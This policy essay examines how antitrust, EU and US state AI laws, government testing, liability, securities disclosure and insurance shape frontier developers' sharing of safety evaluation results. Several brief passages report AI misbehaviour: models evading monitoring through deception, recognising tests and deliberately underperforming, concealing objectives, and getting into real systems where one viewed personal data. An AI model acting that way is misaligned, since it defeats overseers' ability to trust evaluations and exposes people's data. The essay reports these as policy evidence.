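The best evidence that antitrust law deters developers comes from their efforts to stop others copying their models. They have a strong commercial reason to cooperate on this, so if they hold back, the cause must be something other than a lack of incentive. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) testified that its members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to detect copying, and had not discussed how to counter it. Meserole represents companies that would benefit from looser rules, but his account is consistent with the law, which treats joint action against a third party more strictly than exchanging information about that party.

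Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often say privately that their lawyers are a central reason they don't collaborate more. Antitrust law is too unclear for the lawyers to let researchers simply contact their counterparts at other companies. This probably discourages quick, informal warnings more than planned exchanges, which lawyers have time to review.

However, antitrust law evidently has not stopped developers from exchanging a good deal without an exemption. The FMF's members signed their sharing agreement in March 2025, three months after the agencies withdrew the guidelines, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer.

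Developers also withhold information when antitrust law gives them little reason to. OpenAI has limited outside evaluators' time and what they can publish, even though giving them a model doesn't involve a competitor. Most developers don't publish their own transcripts, though they could do so without any agreement with a rival. Secrecy, security and cost explain these choices better than antitrust law does.

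Antitrust law is probably the main obstacle to a joint release rule, and an important obstacle to joint action against copying. It may partly explain why developers are reluctant to exchange results on unreleased models, though they would have commercial reasons to keep those results secret even if the law allowed the exchange. It explains very little of the secrecy about elicitation recipes. It is not a good reason to withhold scoring software or threat-model summaries, because any developer can publish those on its own.

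## What regulators can require or reward

Governments have stronger tools than an antitrust exemption. They can require a developer to publish its evaluation results or report them confidentially, keep its model off the market until the model passes an accepted test, or pay for and protect voluntary sharing. These tools differ in who receives the information.

| Government action | What the regulator gets | What rivals get | What the public gets |
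|---|---|---|---|
| Compels publication | The published document | The published document | The published document |
| Compels confidential reporting | As much detail as the law demands | Nothing, unless the regulator passes on lessons | Nothing, or anonymised totals |
| Makes market access depend on an accepted test | Each developer's result | A description of the test, but not each other's scores | Usually only which models passed |
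| Pays for or protects voluntary sharing | Whatever the grant or protection requires | What the participants agree to share | Often little |

A government can demand more detail in a confidential report because customers and competitors don't see it. But such a report doesn't necessarily add to the field's shared knowledge. If Anthropic had told only a regulator that refusals lowered its model's biology scores, the regulator could have interpreted those scores correctly, while rivals might have gone on underestimating their own models.

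Regulators probably do most to spread methods when they make market access depend on a test, since they can hardly require companies to pass a test without explaining it. Drug regulators took a milder approach with the kidney markers, accepting them without requiring anyone to use them. No law on frontier AI yet does either.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models there to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. A Code of Practice gives the details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act.

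Companies that sign the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) agree to send a Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office by the time they put a model on the market. The report includes evaluation results and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more of these samples, which developers rarely publish, and it gets the report without redactions unless a national security law requires them.

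The public, including rival developers, gets much less. A signatory publishes a summary of the report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary describes the results and safeguards in general terms, and the company can leave out sensitive commercial information or anything that would weaken its safeguards. It could leave out an elicitation method for both reasons.

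Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company is exempt only if it has already shown that the model is comparably safe to another, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators can get much more access than a rival could by opening an account, including access to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards.

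Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials must protect the trade secrets they receive. Meta declined to sign the Code, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show how they do so.

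Fines this large can change a developer's incentives even if they are unlikely. A company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million, so a 1% chance of the full fine costs it €6 million on average. That would outweigh the commercial loss from many confidential reports.

There is little evidence yet on whether the Code has led companies to share more evaluation results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, but mostly because they disclosed more about topics like usage policies. The index also predates the Commission's power to impose fines.

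### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, puts more emphasis on publication. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. With every new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part, which it can do in a system card.

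Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A virology test is clearly relevant to catastrophic risk, but a developer wouldn't have to report how often its model invents facts or cheats at ordinary coding tasks.

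The law requires less disclosure about methods. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses its capability thresholds, but the developer need not publish test items, scoring software, transcripts or elicitation procedures. The developer also chooses its own tests. If it promises few tests in its framework, it will have few results to summarise, and since the state can fine it for breaking its own framework, it has some reason to promise less. But if it later makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

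A developer may redact what it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These duties make it riskier to give a false reason for a redaction, though outsiders still cannot check the reason.

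A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report with anonymised information about safety incidents, but the law doesn't require it to draw lessons from the assessments. The state may therefore learn about the most commercially sensitive models, which only a company's staff can use, without other developers learning anything.

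Even an alarming test result may not count as an incident. Developers may have to report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, but legislators excluded deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The exclusion makes sense, since developers would otherwise have a reason to avoid testing for deception. But it also means outsiders learn about such results only if the developer includes them in a summary.

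Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with European disclosures to regulators. The contrast holds for the main reports, although the Code also provides for public summaries and California also receives some reports in confidence. The larger difference is in enforcement. California's attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation, so one fine, even if certain, would not persuade a developer to publish an unflattering result that it expected to cost $5 million. The embarrassment of a state lawsuit still might.

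Violations are also hard to detect from a summary. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours stronger rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification the state will probably enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

### New York, Illinois and the new auditing laws

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's language on evaluation results and redactions, but requires developers to describe their methods for assessing thresholds "in detail". Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

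The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which can pass summaries of internal-use assessments to other government bodies. From 2028, the office must publish in its annual report any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as long as this doesn't compromise trade secrets or security. It could use the report to warn every developer about a common mistake in testing. This is the clearest way under either state's law to turn confidential reports into shared knowledge, but it depends on officials who can understand the reports and choose to explain what they learn.

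A large developer must file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in New York. This requirement resembles a condition on market access, but the statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not its test results.

New York's final law leaves out some stronger proposals. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The final text omits this requirement, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the law also drops the third-party audits in earlier drafts.

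Illinois kept the audit requirement, so from 2028 each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this the law's biggest departure from those in California and New York. The Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, included protections for both the developer's secrets and the auditor's independence. The auditor could read unredacted copies of everything the developer had published, but the developer could require the auditor to work on site, take no notes and keep the material confidential. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on the findings.

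The audit report would describe any material departure from the law, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the auditor's methodology. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Under the signed act, it sends the same redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency (DLA Piper, 2026), so a private auditor may see more than the state does. Because the audit is about compliance, an auditor could confirm that a developer ran the virology test it had promised without rerunning it or judging whether it was any good.

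| Law | Evaluation results | Evaluation methods | What the developer may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Results and sample transcripts for the AI Office; a general summary for the public | Descriptions for the AI Office | From the public, sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Public summaries for new models; confidential summaries on internal use | A public account of how the developer assesses its thresholds | Trade secrets, and details whose release would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
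| Illinois's act | Public summaries, and a redacted audit report | A public account of how the developer assesses its thresholds, and the auditor's methodology | Trade secrets and the same security details, though the auditor can see them |

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits compliance with the state's AI laws must register, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Auditors can also apply for official status as independent verification organisations. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that developers don't have to hire either kind of auditor. Auditors must include their results and supporting documentation in each audit report and keep the report for at least ten years.

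Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of the sponsors of California's new AI laws, said that industry should not "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The laws make it easier for buyers to trust an outside assessment, but a developer that expects a poor one can still decline the audit. The laws may do more to encourage shared evaluation methods. According to a California State Senate press release, the state will convene working groups to help identify safety standards, and auditors would have a reason to use the same ones. Newsom has since moved some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier companies.

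### Government institutes as testers

Developers have also shared models with governments voluntarily. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. That December, the US and UK institutes published a joint test of OpenAI's o1, described in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The institutes had access for a limited time and gave OpenAI their findings before it released the model.

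The US and UK institutes compared o1 with two other OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The US institute used 40 public cybersecurity challenges, of which o1 solved 45% and the best comparison model 35%. The UK institute used 47, including 32 it had developed privately. On the "apprentice"-level challenges in that set, o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model 46%. The choice of test can therefore change which model appears more capable.

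The exercise gave OpenAI a check of its model that drew on experts from the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, whose help a private evaluator might struggle to get. The public and competitors got a summary and a technical report. The UK institute chose not to publish its biology results. The private challenges also stayed unpublished, which kept them useful for testing later models.

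The institutes also had trouble with elicitation because the version of o1 they tested had problems using tools and formatting its answers. They changed their prompts and software to help it recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to tool use might have scored higher. A developer that gives an outside tester a model without its best elicitation methods can therefore appear open while the tester underestimates the model's ability. In this case, OpenAI may not have had a better version ready.

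By late 2026, the US institute had been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the British one the AI Security Institute. Neither country had a law requiring developers to give these institutes their models. Voluntary participation may encourage openness, because a developer risks less by taking part if it can withdraw. It also gives an institute a reason to be careful about publishing unfavorable results, since it needs the developer's goodwill to see the next model.

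### The White House accord

The accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 requires even less disclosure. According to the National Law Review, the one-page document describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
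2. An internal team checks whether these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The voluntary accord doesn't name an agency to supervise it. It sets no qualifications for auditors or standards for testing, and it doesn't require companies to publish their results. A company could therefore meet all four commitments while sharing its test results only with its own directors and an auditor it had chosen and paid.

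The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. These meetings could spread methods among them, at least those they are willing to share, but wouldn't help developers outside the group. The accord also says it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Independent auditors who reported to a regulator as well as the board would give developers a much stronger incentive to test properly.

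### Why large developers ask for rules

Some developers want binding rules. In September OpenAI supported California's auditing laws and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements, Xinhua reported. On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately renewed their calls for tighter guardrails on advanced AI. Grande (2026) reports in Law360 that they pointed to their companies' recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that did not meet their safety standards.

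A developer has good reason to want a rule that binds all developers, even if it wouldn't follow that rule alone. Customers see only its faults if it publishes its hazard results and its competitors don't, but they can compare developers if all of them publish. The developers also learn from each other's results. A developer may also want to stop losing sales when it pauses and its competitors don't.

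One objection is that large developers want rules because small ones can't afford to comply. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, since a virology test needs the same questions and experts whether the company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If testing and reporting cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, but a start-up with $100 million would spend 20%. Large developers also know more about testing than most officials do, so they can steer a regulator towards the tests they already run, which economists call regulatory capture.

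The state laws largely avoid the problem of fixed costs because companies with revenue below $500 million don't have to publish risk assessments or hire auditors. But a small company could still train a dangerous model, and California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that further legislation might be needed for smaller developers. Capability-based rules like those OpenAI favours could close this gap by applying to any sufficiently capable model, but a small developer with such a model would then have to pay the full fixed costs.

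Regulatory capture is a stronger objection to some rules than to others. SB 53 accepts the system cards that large developers were already writing, so they gave up little by agreeing to the law, but it didn't shut anyone out either. A rule that required a particular company's test would be much more suspicious. Industry is also divided. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditing laws because they might conflict with national and international standards still in development. Large developers' support for a rule doesn't show whether the rule is good, but their support would be more convincing if they also backed measures that made testing cheaper for newcomers.

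### Making rivals share and pay

EU chemicals law requires companies to share some safety data. Under the REACH regulation of 2006, companies must register safety data for any chemical they make or import in quantities of a tonne or more a year. To avoid repeating animal tests, a newcomer must ask earlier registrants for their animal studies and pay a fair share of the cost. If they can't agree, the European Chemicals Agency can let the newcomer rely on a study anyway, and the study's owner can claim an equal share of the cost in court. After twelve years, others can use the registered study summaries for free.

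US pesticide law has a similar system, with more protection for the first company to submit data. A company that submits data on a new active ingredient gets ten years of exclusive use of that data. After that, until fifteen years from submission, a later applicant can rely on the data without permission if it offers to pay. If the companies cannot agree on the amount, arbitrators decide it.

Suppose that firm A pays 12 million for a safety study and firm B later needs the same information. B pays A 6 million, so each has spent 6 million. When firm C arrives, it pays 4 million, which A and B divide equally:

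| Firms using the study | Newcomer pays | Each earlier firm gets back | Each firm's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | – | 12 million |
| A and B | 6 million | 6 million | 6 million |
| A, B and C | 4 million | 2 million | 4 million |

The *n*th firm to join pays 12 ÷ *n* million. Without sharing, the three firms would have spent 36 million running the same study three times.

The rule can also make firms wait for someone else to begin. If A sees only a 50% chance that B will ever join, A's expected cost is 9 million, while B knows it will pay 6 million. A has a reason to go first only if starting early is worth more than 3 million to it. Pesticide law's ten years of exclusive use are one way to reward going first. AI developers need that reward less because they already build hazard tests for their own use.

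Companies objected that sharing took away their trade secrets, an objection the US Supreme Court considered in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on health, safety and environmental data for its pesticides. The Court held that such data could be property under the Constitution. Between 1972 and 1978, pesticide law barred the government from disclosing data marked as trade secrets, or using it to consider a competitor's application, without the owner's permission. If officials broke that guarantee, the government might owe Monsanto compensation. Monsanto had no such claim for data submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978, because it knew the new terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell its pesticides.

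### Whether payment could work for AI tests

Because a chemical is the same whoever makes it, one company's study of it also applies to another company's product. An AI developer's virology score, however, provides no information about a rival's model. Developers could share the test and the human baseline, but each would still have to run the test on its own model.

Suppose that, of the 12 million, building the test and paying the human experts cost 9 million, and running it on a model costs 3 million. Two developers that shared the test would each spend 7.5 million, which is half of the 9 million plus the 3 million to run it. If three shared it, each would spend 6 million, so a newcomer would save half of what it would have spent alone. That would partly answer the objection that testing rules favour large firms.

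The saving shrinks as the test ages. If half the questions have leaked or become too easy after a year, the remaining half is worth 4.5 million, and B should pay only 2.25 million for its share of that. B would then spend 4.5 million replacing the rest and 3 million running the test, for a total of 9.75 million. If A also needs new questions and pays half the cost of writing them, B's total returns to 7.5 million. For AI, an annual subscription to a test that developers maintain together would therefore work better than a one-off payment for an old study. Newcomers could reasonably pay a fuller share for human baselines, which last longer than most test items.

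Chemical companies pay for access to existing studies because they can't sell their products without the data. An AI developer can meet current state laws with tests of its own choosing, so it doesn't have to buy anyone else's. Before making developers share tests, a regulator would have to require a specific test, or at least accept one as sufficient, and update it often enough that developers don't merely train their models to pass. Otherwise, compulsory sharing would mostly lead to disputes over what a test was worth.

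A share of the cost also doesn't compensate a developer for helping its competitors. If B paid A 4.5 million but sharing an elicitation technique with B cost A 20 million in lost business, A would be much worse off. A would then have a reason to leave the technique out of its official test, which would make the test less accurate. A workable rule would probably cover test items, scoring software and human baselines but leave elicitation techniques with their owners. A neutral tester could then check how hard each developer had tried to elicit its model's capabilities.

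*Monsanto* suggests that a US legislature could impose such a rule on future submissions if it announced the terms in advance. Material that developers have already sent to California under confidentiality rules would be harder to pass on to rivals. Those rules mainly protect the summaries from public-records requests, which is weaker protection than the 1972 pesticide law promised, but a developer could still argue that it had relied on them.

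## How liability both prompts and discourages disclosure

Regulators tell developers in advance what they must disclose. Courts usually get involved after someone has been harmed, and decide whether the developer has to pay damages. The threat of damages gives developers a reason to test their models and warn people about the faults they find, but it can also make them reluctant to look for dangers or to record the ones they know about.

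Three ideas from US law help explain how liability affects disclosure. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone else. Failure to warn means not telling users about a danger that the maker knew or should have known about and that users would not have noticed themselves. Discovery is the exchange of evidence before a trial, when each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including emails and test results never meant for publication.

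### What a developer gains and loses

Liability may encourage disclosure because a developer that has to pay for the harm its model causes saves money by preventing it. The developer therefore wants tests that find faults before they do damage, including tests built by other developers. It also wants to warn users, because a customer who knows about a fault is less likely to get hurt and has a weaker claim after ignoring the warning. Courts also treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of what reasonable care is. A developer can therefore defend itself by showing that it runs the same tests as its competitors, but only if someone has shared those tests.

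Warnings help only the people who receive them. A business can act on a warning that its coding agent sometimes deletes files. But the victims of a pathogen made with a model's help may never have used the model or seen its warnings, and a detailed public warning might help the attacker.

Common practice isn't a complete defence either. In a US case decided in 1932, barges sank in a storm because the tugs towing them had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

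It is also unclear who would pay for some of the harm AI agents do. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, Anthropic has told investors that customers might sue it even when they configured or supervised the agent themselves, and that the law on such cases is unsettled. This uncertainty weakens the incentive to prevent harm, but it also gives developers a reason to document an agent's limits, so they can argue the customer knew about them.

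Liability can also discourage disclosure, because test results can be used as evidence against the developer. If a developer releases a model despite a test showing that it gives dangerous help, and someone then uses it in an attack, the test record proves that the developer knew of the danger. The victims' lawyers can get the record through discovery once they sue, but if the developer has published it, they can read it before deciding whether to sue. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) lists legal liability among the main obstacles to sharing safety information, and adds that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

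Liability gives developers a stronger reason to avoid recording evaluation results than to avoid publishing them. Keeping a result private doesn't protect it from discovery in a lawsuit, and a court can punish a company that expects a lawsuit and destroys evidence. Publishing still adds some risk, because it can prompt suits that nobody would otherwise have brought.

A developer can try to keep its test results out of discovery by having lawyers commission the tests, since US law protects some work done for lawyers. This can fail, as it did in 2020 when a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, even though a law firm had directed the consultant's work. The tactic also discourages sharing, because a company that shows protected material to outsiders can lose the protection.

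### When leaving out a safeguard is negligent

Hand proposed a cost-benefit test for negligence in 1947. Under this test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution's cost, *B*, is less than *P* × *L*, where *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose a $5 million safeguard would eliminate a 1% chance that a model will cause a $1 billion loss. The expected loss without it is $10 million, so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. If the safeguard removed only part of the risk, it would have to lower the chance of harm by more than half a percentage point to be worth its cost.

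The example shows how liability depends on what a developer knows, although juries rarely do this arithmetic and nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe so precisely.

If the developer knew about the danger from a test it ran, its own records are evidence against it. Its expected cost is $10 million, and a US court may add punitive damages if the developer consciously ignored the risk. Punitive damages equal to the ordinary damages would raise the expected cost to $20 million. But a developer that responds to the test by spending $5 million on the safeguard can use the same records to show that it took reasonable care.

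A developer that should have tested but didn't is also negligent, because the law covers dangers the developer should have known about. The claimants have to prove what a proper test would have found, perhaps years after the developer retired the model. If this halves their chance of winning, the developer's expected cost falls from $10 million to $5 million, and adding the safeguard no longer saves it money. Punitive damages are also less likely, unless the claimants can show that the developer avoided the test on purpose.

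Sharing the result with rivals changes their position more than the developer's own. A rival with a similar model can no longer say that nobody could have foreseen the danger. It has to check its own model, and if it finds the same fault, it too must choose between spending $5 million and risking $10 million. Its lawyers might prefer that it never received the warning. The developer that shared the result benefits if it has already paid for the safeguard, since its rivals now have to match that spending. If it hasn't paid, it has given several competitors evidence that it knew about the danger.

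### How a duty to test removes the gain from ignorance

According to disclosure theory, a developer may choose not to test because buyers may pay more for an untested model than for one with a bad result. Liability can add another reason. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has the dangerous fault, and that without the fault it is harmless. Before any test, the expected loss is 20% of $10 million, or $2 million. A $5 million safeguard would cost more than that, so the developer isn't negligent if it releases the model without one.

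Now suppose a test that reliably finds the fault costs $500,000. A developer that runs the test, and adds the safeguard only if the test finds the fault, spends $1.5 million on average. That is $500,000 for the test plus a 20% chance of spending $5 million on the safeguard. The table compares the developer's options, assuming it pays for any harm it causes negligently.

| What the developer does | Expected cost without a duty to test | Expected cost with a duty to test |
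|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | 0 | $2 million |
| Tests, and adds the safeguard if necessary | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Tests, and ignores a bad result | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |

A developer with no duty to test saves $1.5 million by not testing. If it had that duty and didn't test, it would have to pay for any harm that a test would have prevented, so testing would be cheaper. A court could impose this duty without a new statute, because testing costs $1.5 million and prevents $2 million of expected harm. Under Hand's rule, skipping any test that cost less than $1 million would be negligent.

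In practice, a developer can't be sure that a court will identify its model as the cause or agree that it should have run the test. In this example, testing is cheaper only if claimants would have more than a 75% chance of winning against a developer that skipped the test. If their chances are lower, a statutory penalty for not testing could still make testing the cheaper option. The duty to test would also have to cover the quality of the test, or a developer could run an easy one and use the good result in its defence. Current state laws mostly let developers choose their own tests.

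A revised EU directive on product liability, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. This makes it harder for a developer to hide a bad test result, but it is less useful against one that never ran the test, because the order covers only evidence the company already has.

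### The lawsuits of 2026

On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over the alleged dangers of ChatGPT. *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it's unsafe for children* (Gold, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of deceptive practices, negligence and breaking product liability law, and wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. In April, Florida had also opened a criminal investigation over ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available online and had not encouraged harm. In response to the June suit, it pointed to its age prediction, parental controls and other protections for minors.

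Florida's attorney general says that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings, according to Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks* (2026). Legal Newsline's *Florida accuses OpenAI, CEO of deceptive practices* adds that the company allegedly disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. These allegations show how liability could both discourage and prompt disclosure. If employees put their warnings in writing, Florida can demand them in discovery, which might make other companies' lawyers nervous about what their staff write. But Florida also accuses OpenAI of assuring users that ChatGPT was safe while concealing the risks, an accusation that would be much harder to make if the company had published the warnings.

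Eight more states, including Iowa and Kansas, sued OpenAI in mid-October. Each filed in its own state courts, and they accuse the company of failing to protect vulnerable users, including children and the elderly (PYMNTS, *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues*). The suits rely on consumer-protection laws (WDBO, *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children*, 2026). The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026), and they want OpenAI to give up its profits from child users (Newsradio WFLA Orlando, *Eight States File Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

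Consumer-protection law punishes misleading claims, so it makes selective disclosure riskier. If a developer advertises strong safeguards while its own tests show that they often fail, a state has an obvious case against it. The developer could avoid this by publishing the bad results too, or by making fewer claims about safety. The states' suits also concern harm to identifiable users, so they give OpenAI more reason to improve its tests of how ChatGPT treats a distressed teenager than to improve its virology tests.

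Plaintiffs can challenge wider dangers through the law of public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with something the whole public shares, such as safety. Public admissions could be useful evidence in such a case. A lawsuit that non-profits filed in November cites company leaders' statements and disclosed incidents. The lawsuit is the most direct support for the view that openness invites litigation. However, the leaders' statements are not evaluation data, and outsiders would probably have learned about some of the incidents anyway.

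The FTC is also investigating AI developers, in an inquiry that became public in September. The FTC can demand a company's internal documents without first suing it, and generally has to keep them confidential. The government can therefore get evaluation data that rivals and the public don't see, unless the investigation ends in a lawsuit or a published report.

There seems to be no evidence yet that these cases have changed what developers publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes their practices before the first of these suits, but there is no comparable later edition. Developers have continued to publish unflattering information. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a 2026 risk report in which Anthropic warns that its models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe, and might deliberately underperform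 on them. However, nothing connects this report to the lawsuits, and the states sued OpenAI, not Anthropic. A better test would be whether OpenAI's system cards become less detailed than its competitors' after June 2026.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public must not mislead investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. If its registration statement leaves one out, investors who lose money can sue. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, is for a planned share sale. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, nearly a third of the 335-page document describes risks.

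Several of the warnings are about evaluations. Anthropic says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warns that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company cannot guarantee it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. In an earlier draft, the company called models' possible awareness of tests "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

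Anthropic's filing also describes incidents that have already happened. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* says the filing describes four models getting into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, after an outside evaluation partner mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. The sessions involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and one early model gained administrator access and viewed someone's personal information. Securities law gives companies a reason to disclose such incidents, because US courts have let investors sue over warnings that presented a risk as hypothetical after it had already occurred.

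The law does much less to prompt companies to disclose evaluation results. An investor wants to know whether a failed test could reduce the value of the shares, and a general warning that tests are unreliable may be enough to protect the company. The passages the press has quoted would help a rival very little, because they don't give Anthropic's test methods or scores.

Critics also disagree about how candid the filing is. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic downplays the danger and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. The website The State of AI explains that a company might do this because describing the danger as its own staff do would give every plaintiff's lawyer a damaging document. But its staff may publicly contradict a filing that understates the danger. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, for example, has put the chance that AI could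 kill humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

One passage in the filing supports the argument that developers have a stake in each other's safety. Anthropic warns that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt its own business. Companies have reason to list every possible risk in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't show how much Anthropic would pay to prevent a rival's accident. Wang and Soni also report that, in the draft, Anthropic expected the market to reward safe AI but called the returns on its safety spending uncertain.

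### Whether insurers ask for test results

Insurers could create a private market for evaluation data. An insurer wants to know how likely accidents are, and it could offer a lower premium to a developer with good results. Developers would lose less by sharing results with an insurer than by publishing them, because the insurer doesn't build competing models and can keep the results confidential. They would also have a reason to be honest, since an insurer can often refuse to pay if a customer concealed something important when applying.

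It isn't clear whether insurers already ask frontier developers for evaluation results. Insurers may not be able to offer enough cover to have much influence. Anthropic says in its filing that it may not be able to insure itself adequately, and that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

In the negligence example, there is a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss. An insurer that covered the full loss could cut the premium by up to $10 million if the developer installed the $5 million safeguard. An insurer that covered only the first $100 million would save just $1 million on average, so it couldn't offer a discount large enough to pay for the safeguard. Insurers are therefore more likely to encourage testing for everyday failures, such as deleted files or leaked customer data, than for catastrophic misuse.

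### Protecting reports without hiding the facts

Sharing safety information can itself create legal risk, which a law could remove through a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from penalties or lawsuits for a defined kind of conduct. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop with 22 experts. Participants asked what would protect a developer, evaluator or government body that disclosed a danger before anyone had a way to reduce it. They suggested a safe harbour because people may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress the information. The workshop did not produce a detailed design or estimate how much more developers would share.

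Medicine and aviation already have working systems for sharing safety reports with some legal protection. Under a US law passed in 2005, a hospital can send an account of a medical error to an approved patient safety organisation, which studies reports from many hospitals. Lawyers generally can't obtain that account or use it in court. The law doesn't protect the patient's original medical records, so the patient can still find out what happened and sue.

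NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation mistakes and near misses since 1976, mostly from individuals such as pilots. It removes names before passing on the lessons. The aviation regulator doesn't use the reports to punish anyone, except when they involve accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the regulator learns about it another way. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues cited this system as a model for a body, independent of both government and industry, that could hold information about AI risks.

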